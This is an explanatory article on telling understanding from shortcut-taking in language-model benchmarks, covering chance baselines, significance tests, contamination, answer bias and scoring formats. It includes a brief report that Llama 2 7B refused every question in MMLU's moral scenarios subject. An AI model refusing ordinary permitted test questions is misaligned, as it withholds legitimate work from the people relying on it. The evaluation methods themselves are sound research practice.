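# Telling understanding from answer-matching in language-model tests

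## What a test score leaves unexplained

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a text by training on very large collections of writing. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, each with a short list of options, one of which counts as correct. A popular one, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and world history, according to the science journalist Ananya in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*.

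A high score on anatomy questions may mean that the model has learned anatomy, but a model can also pick the right option because the options give it away, because it met the question in training, or because it got lucky. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. They therefore alter the test by hiding the question, shuffling the options, rewording the text or changing the facts, and see how the score changes.

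### From question to score

Here is a question from an imaginary test of elementary physics:

> A pot of water boils in the open air at the top of a high mountain. How does its boiling point compare with the boiling point at sea level?
>
> A. It is higher, because the air presses harder on the water.
>
> B. It is the same, because water always boils at 100 °C.
>
> C. It is lower, because the air presses less hard on the water.
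>
> D. It is lower, because the air holds less oxygen.

The right option is C, and the three wrong options are usually called distractors. An evaluator sends the model the question and options as one piece of text, with an instruction to reply with a single letter. Evaluators often put a few solved questions first to show the format. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used five per subject.

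Evaluators read off the answer in one of two ways. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an evaluator can look at the four tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the answer is due and take the likeliest. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) follows this method. It takes the model's raw scores for the letters, *z*, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

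p(C) = e^z(C) / [e^z(A) + e^z(B) + e^z(C) + e^z(D)]

If a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.20, it has answered C and earns one point. It would earn the same point if it gave C a probability of 0.99, or 0.26 with the other three slightly lower.

Another way to score a multiple-choice test is to let the model write a response and then look for the answer letter in the text. Stanford CRFM chose this method because many companies' interfaces do not provide token probabilities. The tester then has to decide what counts as answering "C". The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) accepts a response if the text, or its last non-empty line, begins with the correct letter. Read literally, this rule rejects the response "So the answer is C" even when C is correct. Such details matter. In Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*,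 different implementations of MMLU gave widely different scores for the same models and even changed their ranking.

Suppose a physics test has 200 questions, each with four options, and a model answers 124 correctly, for a score of 62%. The test, the model and its results are invented so that every check can use the same round numbers. The chance level, or the expected score from random guessing, is 1/k for questions with k options. Here it is 25%, or 50 questions. The model answered 74 more than that correctly, and the score doesn't show how.

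### Other ways to reach 62%

In the boiling-point question, "lower" appears in options C and D, and air pressure appears in A and C. C is the only option that shares a half with two others. This tends to happen when a test writer starts from the right answer and makes the wrong ones by changing one part at a time. A model that had learned this pattern could choose C without reading the question. Patterns like this, which lead to the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure, are called shortcuts.

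Shortcuts, such as words that tend to appear in right answers, can account for nearly all of a good score. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance at choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they altered the dataset to break the correlation, BERT dropped to roughly random guessing. To look for shortcuts in a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can run a choices-only test, showing the model the options without the question. The score should fall a long way if it rested on understanding the questions, and hold up if it rested on shortcuts.

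A score can also reflect answer bias, a model's preference for a certain letter, position or label regardless of the question. If the right answer were C in 70 of the physics test's 200 questions, a model that always replied "C" would score 35%. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) measured this preference in Meta's Llama 3.1 by offering four options with identical content, running through every order of the labels, and averaging the probability that each letter received. An unbiased model would give each letter 25%. On a real question, moving the right option to a new letter reveals the bias if the model stays with the old letter instead of following the content, as a model that understood the question would.

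Contamination means that the test questions, or near copies of them, were in the model's training data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare it to a student who finds the answer key on the internet and reproduces it. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of two benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders mostly cannot check for contamination when a company keeps its training data private, but they can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Understanding should carry over to the new questions, but memorised answers will not.

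Partial knowledge is harder to interpret, because the model does have some of the knowledge being tested. A model might have learned that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without having learned why. It can rule out options A and B but has to guess between C and D. On a 200-question test, a model that knew 48 of the answers and could narrow each of the other 152 to two options would score 48 + 76 = 124 on average. Asking the questions without options exposes this, because the model can no longer rule out wrong answers.

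Luck can explain a good part of the score of 124, but not all of it. A model that knew 99 answers and guessed blindly on the other 101 questions would, on average, get about 25 of those right, which also gives a score of 124. Reordering the options changes which questions the blind guesses get right.

So we would expect a score of 62% both from a model that knows 99 answers and from one that knows 48. If shortcuts or contamination also raised the score, the model could know even fewer. All five explanations could be partly true of the same model.

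### From Clever Hans to language inference

The problem is older than computers. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that the horse succeeded only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners made tiny involuntary movements as the taps reached the right number, and the horse was reacting to those. Pfungst discovered this by removing cues that the horse would not have needed if it were doing arithmetic.

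Two groups did much the same to language tests in 2018. Both targeted natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers had shown paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailed), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (open) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradicted).

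Nobody should be able to label a hypothesis reliably without its premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, where always giving the most common label would get 34%. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, it got about 53% against 35%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that hinted at the label. They often used "nobody" and "no" in contradictions, and they tended to make entailed sentences short and neutral ones long. They also mentioned cats in contradictions, presumably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

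Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets. On six, their model did better than always guessing the most common label, even though it never saw the premise. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result from any system was 80.6%. On one of the other four, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, it did no better than that guess. Only some datasets have this weakness, so an evaluator has to check each one.

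A classifier trained to find clues proves that the clues exist, but not that another model uses them. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test items into "easy" ones, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap is strong evidence that the system relied on clues, though the hard items may also be hard for legitimate reasons, and 72.7% is still about twice the score expected from guessing among three labels.

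These systems are old, but later studies have examined newer datasets and models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in datasets written by language models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of the models' above-chance score remained. Systems that answered directly kept 36–72% of it on MultiNLI and 14–29% on ANLI, whose hypotheses were written to fool strong models.

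The evidence points to shortcuts rather than contamination, though contamination was plausible because MultiNLI is old and widely copied. If models were relying on memory, then after the nouns were deleted they should have kept more of their score on items whose text appears in the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of that in two models with public training data. They also built 368 new items from text published after 1 September 2026, which no model could have seen. With the nouns deleted, all eight language models kept more of their score on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items written without its clues. The advantage reversed when the researchers instead deleted the small words that carry the clues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not show the wide gap between MultiNLI and ANLI, but it answered only 400 items per task, so it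 is too early to say that reasoning solves the problem.

### What would count as having learned it

Ruling out other explanations for a test score is useful only if it is clear what it means for a model to have learned a concept. A workable definition is that the model answers correctly across different wordings, formats and uses, and gives different answers when the facts differ.

For the boiling-point question, this means the model should also answer correctly when a climber wonders why the tea water bubbles before it is properly hot. It should be able to write the explanation without seeing options, and to work out that potatoes need longer on the mountain. If the pot moves from the mountain top to the bottom of a mine far below sea level, the answer should change to A. Both halves of the definition are needed. A model that has only linked "boiling point" to "lower" may answer every rewording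 correctly, but it will get the mine question wrong. The rewordings are still necessary, because a model that changes its answer whenever the question changes may get the mine question right and the tea question wrong. No model or person meets this standard perfectly, so it is better to treat it as a matter of degree.

Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from the 1950s, when testers had to defend measures of things that no one can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores rise with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, so the tester gathers more results. The scores also rise with fellow students' ratings of tenseness, which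 fits anxiety. They have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result validates the test, but testers can be more confident in an explanation when it predicts the whole pattern of results and its rivals do not.

Language-model benchmarks often lack evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

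### Whether behaviour can show understanding

All of this assumes that behaviour is evidence of understanding, but some philosophers deny that it is enough. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic argument. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Imagine that a huge team writes down every one in which the second person's replies are sensible, and stores them all in a machine. Whatever the user types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

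Block argues that his machine refutes a definition of intelligence even if nobody could build it, because a counterexample need only be possible. He puts the number of conversations involved at perhaps 10^1500, more than the particles in the universe. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

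The dispute over language models is also about meaning. Sceptics hold that training on text teaches the form of language and nothing about the world. In an example that Mitchell and Krakauer discuss, a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt one. Others reply that meaning comes from the role a concept plays among other concepts, and that text may be enough to learn such roles. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided".

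Studying the inner workings of models has helped, but hasn't settled whether they understand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as a grasp of connections. It cites an internal pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whether the Golden Gate Bridge was described in different ways, mentioned in different languages or shown in pictures. When researchers strengthened the pattern enough, the model said it was the bridge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it in a robust or appropriate way. The bridge experiment partly addresses this concern, since changing the pattern changed the model's behaviour. But Beckmann and Queloz also stress that such mechanisms exist alongside memorised fragments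 and crude rules of thumb in the same model. It may therefore be better to ask which mechanism is handling a given task than whether the model as a whole understands.

Evaluators can work on that narrower question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. Behavioural tests provide evidence about the functional kind but don't settle whether a model has the other. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which means assuming that the model is only looking things up and seeing whether the evidence can refute that.

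Behavioural evidence can't rule out Block's full machine, which has every answer by construction, but it can rule out a lookup table that could actually exist, because such a table has gaps. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Similarly, a stored answer about mountains doesn't answer a question about the bottom of a mine.

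## Measuring how far a score is above chance

The physics model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly, and blind guessing would get 50 right on average. Before asking what explains the other 74, an evaluator should check that luck can't, and put the score on a scale that allows comparison with other tests. Both calculations are short, and mistakes are easier to make in deciding what score to expect from chance.

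### Testing a score against guessing

If a guesser picks one of the four options at random on every question, each guess has a 1/4 probability of being right, independently of the others. The number of right answers therefore follows a binomial distribution. With n questions and a chance level of c, the mean is n × c, and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) is √(n × c × (1 − c)). For the physics test, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.1, so roughly seven guessers in ten would get between 44 and 56 right.

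The binomial test gives the probability that a guesser does at least as well as the model. For a model with x right answers, it is

p = sum, for i from x to n, of (n choose i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(n − i)

where "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i questions out of n. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. On the physics test, 60 right answers give p = 0.062 and 61 give p = 0.045, so the model needs 61, or 30.5%. For 124 right answers, p is less than 1 in 10^26.

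Short tests require much higher scores to reach significance. With 20 four-option questions, a model must get 9 right, or 45%. A model can also know some of the answers and still miss the threshold. One that knew 8 of the 200 physics answers and guessed the rest would average 56 correct and usually fall short.

The binomial test leaves open how precise the 62% is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that someone could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures by how much:

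SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the score, and the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 55.3% to 68.7%.

This interval relies on an approximation that fails on small tests. For example, if a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and found that with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which standard software can compute. For the physics model, the Wilson interval runs from 55.1% to 68.4%, so the choice of interval makes little difference on a test of this size.

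### Putting scores on one scale

A score of 62% is worth more on a four-option test than on a true-or-false test, where guessing gives 50%. Rescaling corrects for this:

rescaled score = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect model scores 1. The physics model scores (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.49. On a true-or-false test, where chance is 50%, 62% correct would score only 0.24.

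Some exams for people apply the same correction through negative marking. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies exam scoring rules to 31 language models, gives the rule as one point for a right answer, minus 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, and zero for a skipped question. The physics model would earn 124 − 76/3 ≈ 98.7 points out of 200, which is again 0.49. Under negative marking, though, a test-taker who knows about the penalty can choose to skip a question.

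A rescaled score of 0.49 is the share of answers that a model knows if the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, as the model described earlier that knew 99 answers did. But the model that knew 48 answers and narrowed the other 152 to two options has the same rescaled score, even though it knew a much smaller share.

Elimination scoring, another of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, would separate these two models. The test-taker eliminates the options it judges wrong and scores the share of distractors eliminated, or zero if it eliminates the right answer. The first model would score about 0.50, assuming it eliminates nothing when it can only guess. The second would score 0.75. With real models, elimination scoring changed the rankings more than rewording the instructions did, while negative marking gave rankings close to those by plain accuracy.

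### The retained share

To measure how much of a score survives a change to the test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the retained share:

R = (changed score − c) / (original score − c)

Suppose an evaluator alters the physics questions and the model now gets 87 right, or 43.5%. It has kept half of its score above chance, since R = (43.5 − 25) / (62 − 25) = 0.5, although it has kept 70% of its raw score. An R of 1 means no loss, 0 means a fall to chance, and a negative value means a fall below chance. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, also start from 1/k when they estimate how much a model gains from seeing the options.

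R is unreliable when the original score is close to chance. One more right answer on the changed test moves R by 1.4 percentage points for the physics model, but by 7 points for a model that began with 64 right answers, only 14 above chance. The formula also assumes the chance level is the same in both versions. If the change removes a distractor, the chance level rises from 25% to 33%, and the evaluator should rescale each score with its own chance level before dividing.

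Because the two scores come from the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question. Suppose 47 of the physics answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. The score fell by 18.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.9 points.

R is a ratio, so it needs a different method. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the bootstrap, which means drawing a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating R. They do this 1,000 times to see how widely the results vary.

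### When 1/k is the wrong baseline

*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) shows that random guessing scores 1/k on average even if some answers are right more often than others. But in that case, a model without knowledge can score higher by always giving the most common answer. That score is called the majority baseline. In the earlier example of answer bias, it was 35%, from always replying "C". Using 35% instead of 25% as the baseline lowers the physics model's rescaled score from 0.49 to 0.42.

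The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, without showing it the evidence passages. It got 64.5% of 248 test questions right, or about 160. Random guessing would get 124 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a binomial test against 1/2 would put the classifier well above chance. But always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.9%, which is one more question right than the classifier got.

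The majority baseline is a natural standard for a classifier like this one, which can learn the most common answer from its training examples. A language model that has seen no examples from the test could settle on the most common letter only by luck, but the binomial test doesn't account for this luck because it assumes an independent guess on each question.

Some tests mix questions with different numbers of options. If half of the physics questions had only two options, a guesser would expect 50 + 25 = 75 right answers, or 37.5%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, rescales the score for each question separately and then averages the results. A right answer always counts as 1, while a wrong one counts as −1/3 with four options and −1 with two.

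*FactoryBench* (2026), on industrial machines, does the same across question formats. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance when a model marks each of several statements true or false, but it is well above chance on a four-option question. The significance test also has to account for this difference, because the ordinary binomial distribution assumes the same chance of success on every question. Yauney and Mimno use the Poisson binomial distribution, which lets that chance vary.

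The correct baseline matters most for weak models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026), a small LLaMA model's score of 31% on multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options was not significantly better than guessing.

### Questions that come in groups

Reading tests often have several questions on one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so each extra question adds less information than a separate one would, and the ordinary standard error is too small. Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

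SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

Here s_i is 1 if the model got question i right and 0 if not, and s̄ is the average score. The sum includes every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. When a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose the physics test had 50 diagrams with four questions each and, in the extreme case, the model always got all four questions about a diagram right or all four wrong. The 200 questions would then provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard error would double from 3.4 to 6.9 points.

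Miller's results for Anthropic's models show how much the correction varies between real benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions and groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 on 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 from 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 on 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

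Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now computes these errors directly from evaluation results. But Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests, even clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely.

Grouping questions can also affect the comparison with chance. If a model guesses independently on each question, its number of right answers follows a binomial distribution however the questions are grouped. But a model that knows nothing may still guess consistently, for example by choosing the same wrong option in every translation of a question. If a guessing model's answers to the 50 physics diagrams were either all right or all wrong, the threshold for significance would rise from 61 right answers to 76.

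The format of a task can make answers depend on one another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models matched three written answers one-to-one with their writers, so a model that got two right had to get the third right too. The study therefore compares whole sessions of three matches with chance, which is an average of one correct match per session.

### The best of many prompts

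The instructions and solved examples that come with a question can change a model's score considerably. Researchers therefore often try many prompts and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno argue that the fair comparison is then with the best of equally many guessers. If F(x) is the probability that one guesser gets x or fewer right, the probability that the best of t guessers gets at least x right is

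p(max) = 1 − F(x − 1)^t

A single guesser has a 4.5% chance of getting at least 61 questions right on the physics test. With 20 guessers, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 60%. The best of the 20 would average 61.6 right, or about 31%. When 20 models are tested, a model would need 69 right for its score to be significantly above chance.

Yauney and Mimno ran six small language models on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 prompts per experiment, each with a different set of solved examples. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

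They had deliberately made the setting hard by compressing the models heavily and using at most 200 questions per task. When they reanalysed published results, a smaller share failed: 3.3% and 6.0% in two sets of experiments with 10 prompts each, and 9.8% in one with 320 prompts and 1,000 questions per task. Readers often can't make this correction themselves. In a random sample of 20 conference papers, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of attempts.

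The stronger baseline is probably a little too strict, because it assumes that the guessers are independent, while one model's answers to two prompts usually overlap. Researchers do not need it if they choose a prompt on one set of questions and then run it once on a fresh set, which is the cleaner solution when there are enough questions. A score of 124 is well above both baselines. The correction matters more for altered tests, such as the choices-only test, where an evaluator might conclude from a score of 31% that the options hint at the answer.

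### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Altering a test can also push a model towards one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI inference items with the nouns deleted, compared with 52% of the intact items. A model that nearly always gives the same one of three labels will score close to 33%, even if the probabilities behind its answers still separate the items well.

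Centred accuracy corrects for this. For each possible answer, the evaluator averages the model's score (here the logarithm of the probability) over all items. The evaluator then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each item and takes the highest result. An invented example:

| | Entailed | Open | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this item | −1.2 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Average over all items | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.8 |
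| Difference | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The model's raw score on this item is highest for "open", as it is on almost every item. But its score for "entailed" is unusually high here, so the centred answer is "entailed".

Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share was 22% by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the shift towards one label, so the raw figure would have badly understated how much the model could still do.

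Centring doesn't use the right answers, and it doesn't always make a model look better. On the first part of ANLI, the harder inference dataset, it changed the measured drops of four other models by less than 2.5 points, some up and some down.

The method requires the model's answer probabilities, and it works best when the right answers are spread fairly evenly across the options. If 65% of the right answers are "yes", a good model should favour "yes" on average, and centring would remove some of that justified preference.

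For the BioASQ questions, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead used AUC, the probability that the model scores "yes" higher on a randomly chosen question where "yes" is right than on a randomly chosen question where it is wrong. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the mix of answers.

### How weak test-takers really score

A chance level of 1/k assumes that a test-taker with no knowledge finds all the options equally attractive. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, can check this by fitting a curve to the results on each question:

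P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P(θ) is the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The guessing parameter, c, is the value P(θ) approaches as ability falls. Researchers estimate c from the data, so it can differ from 1/k.

Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, fitted a version of this curve to the answers of 2,802 students on a 30-question mechanics test. Every question had five options, so 1/k was 20%. The guessing parameters ranged from 2% to 34%, and 21 of the 30 were below 20%. The sum of all 30 implies that the weakest students would get 4.3 questions right, compared with 6 from random guessing.

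Strong distractors are the likely reason. In *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), two questions had guessing parameters of 0. Both dealt with the common belief that more energetic light travels faster, and students who hadn't learned otherwise almost always chose a wrong option. Option B in the boiling-point question (water always boils at 100 °C) may attract people in the same way. On a test full of such options, a student who scores 25% may already have learned something.

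Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated guessing parameters for 41,871 questions from 11 language-model benchmarks. The values were generally higher on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, and unusually high on many individual questions, which they take as a possible sign of contamination. High values are weak evidence of contamination, because anything that helps weak models answer correctly, including a shortcut, will raise the parameter. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) accordingly defines the parameter as covering both chance-level success and success that doesn't depend on knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' estimates also rest on only 12 models, four of them chosen for being relatively weak, so there is little evidence about any single question.

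*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) avoids the estimation problem by fixing the parameter at 1/k. This is simpler, but it brings back the assumption that the weakest models choose evenly among the options.

### Scores below chance

A guesser would get about 50 of the physics questions right on average, and has a 4.1% chance of getting 39 or fewer. A model that scored 39 would be significantly below chance, which ignorance alone doesn't explain. Something is steering the model away from the right options, so its answers contain information about which options are right. On a true-or-false test, an evaluator could flip every answer and get a score above chance.

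A misconception can push a score below chance, as with the questions about light, but so can causes unrelated to the subject. In *SwaFlow* (2026), a language model scored below chance on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and its score matched the score from always answering "no".

The scoring method can also shift a score away from chance. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to a true and a false completion of the same text. In one condition, the true completion was more probable slightly less than half the time. An earlier draft attributed this to the simplicity of the false rules. The final version withdraws that explanation because the false completions were slightly shorter on average, which was enough to push the result below half.

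A score slightly below chance may be only noise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 47.7% on RTE, an inference dataset with two labels. That is about 132 of 277 items, which is less than one standard deviation (8.3 items) below the 138.5 expected from random guessing.

In the author-matching study, DeepSeek V4 averaged 0.69 correct answers per session against an expected 1, with p = 0.045. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* treats this as suggestive only, which seems right because the study covered six models. If all six had been guessing, the chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 would still have been roughly one in four.

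The average can also miss a real pattern. Another model's average in the study was not significantly below chance (p = 0.12), but the model got all three matches wrong in 24 of 42 sessions. Two of the six possible matchings are entirely wrong, so guessing would produce about 14 such sessions. The difference was significant (p = 0.003), and the model erred in a consistent direction.

A score above chance likewise shows that a model's answers contain information about the correct ones, but not where that information came from. On their new items in MultiNLI's style, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested a classifier that was given only the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 65.5% of the items correctly, where chance is 33.3%. Its rescaled score is therefore 0.48, almost the same as the physics model's 0.49.

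## Checking that the format is not hiding knowledge

A model that scores at chance may know nothing about the subject, or it may know the answers but be unable to give them in the required form, or the scoring software may misread them. The physics model's 62% rules out a complete failure of this kind, but the evaluator could have failed to recognise some right answers among the 76 it marked wrong.

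### Scoring the text of each option

An evaluator can read an answer from the probabilities of the option letters or from the text the model writes. Another way is to leave out the letters and score the wording of each option. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed testing standard, illustrates this with a school question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of. The evaluator gives the model the question followed by "Answer:" and computes the probability that the next words are "basalt", "iron", "magma" or "quartz". The most probable option counts as the model's answer.

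The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to lose to short ones. One correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. Another subtracts the log-probability that the same text has without the question:

corrected score = ln P(option | question) − ln P(option | "Answer:")

Here are invented values for the boiling-point question, where C is right:

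| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln P with the question | −26.1 | −24.4 | −24.0 | −21.2 |
| Characters | 58 | 53 | 60 | 47 |
| ln P per character | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| ln P without the question | −33.1 | −30.4 | −33.0 | −27.2 |
| Difference | 7.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

D, the shortest option, has the highest uncorrected score, but C scores highest under either correction. Gu and colleagues recommend subtraction for benchmarks with unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" where a model would more readily write "bathtub". Corrections can also raise scores by accident. Dividing by the number of characters did this slightly for some models on yes/no questions, because it favours "yes", which is one letter longer than "no".

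### When the readings disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave MMLU questions to six models trained to follow instructions and told them to reply with a single letter. They compared the most likely letter at the start of each reply with the option given in the written reply. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, the two disagreed on 51.4% of questions. The model scored 34.9% by letter probability and 41.0% by written reply. The scores differed much less than the answers because many disagreements were between two wrong options and others offset each other in the scores.

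Models like this one often open with a word such as "Sure", so the evaluator compares letter probabilities at a point where the model was not about to write a letter. The problem was smaller in the largest Llama 2 model, where the two readings disagreed 13.2% of the time and their scores differed by 1.7 points. It was also smaller in three Mistral models, where the two scores for each model differed by less than a point. *Look at the Text*, a 2024 follow-up, also found that written answers were more stable than letter probabilities when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose two readings already agreed.

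A model's written replies don't always score higher than its letter probabilities. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so all its written replies counted as wrong, but its letter probabilities could still be scored. An evaluator who wants to know what a user would get should count the refusals as failures, though they are little evidence of what the model knows.

Written replies also need interpreting, and software often gets this wrong. On a set of opinion questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple text matching classified only 55% of replies correctly, while a model they had trained on hand-labelled replies reached 99%. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), by Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, compares ways of extracting the chosen option. They found that traditional methods often underestimate what models can do, and that language models used to extract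 the answer make systematic errors. Stricter format instructions make extraction easier, but Molfese and colleagues found that they can also hurt the model's reasoning.

### Why letters are hard for weak models

To answer with a letter, a model has to identify the right option and then produce its label. Scoring the option texts instead removes the labelling step and leaves the model to continue a text, as it was trained to do.

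Gu and colleagues compared the two formats on 15 base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models were close to chance with lettered options but above chance when scored by option text. They also tested OLMo-7B-0424 at different points in its training. It stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its option-text score was already rising. An evaluator who used only letters would have concluded that it had learned nothing about MMLU's 57 subjects until then.

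Option-text scoring hides knowledge in strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge when scored by answer letter and 69.0% when scored by option text. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) explains part of the gap with a question about which of several things has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one is a horse, so a model that can't see the other options can't know whether "puppy" is right. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the ARC Challenge questions, and it classified 31% of them as depending on the other options in this way.

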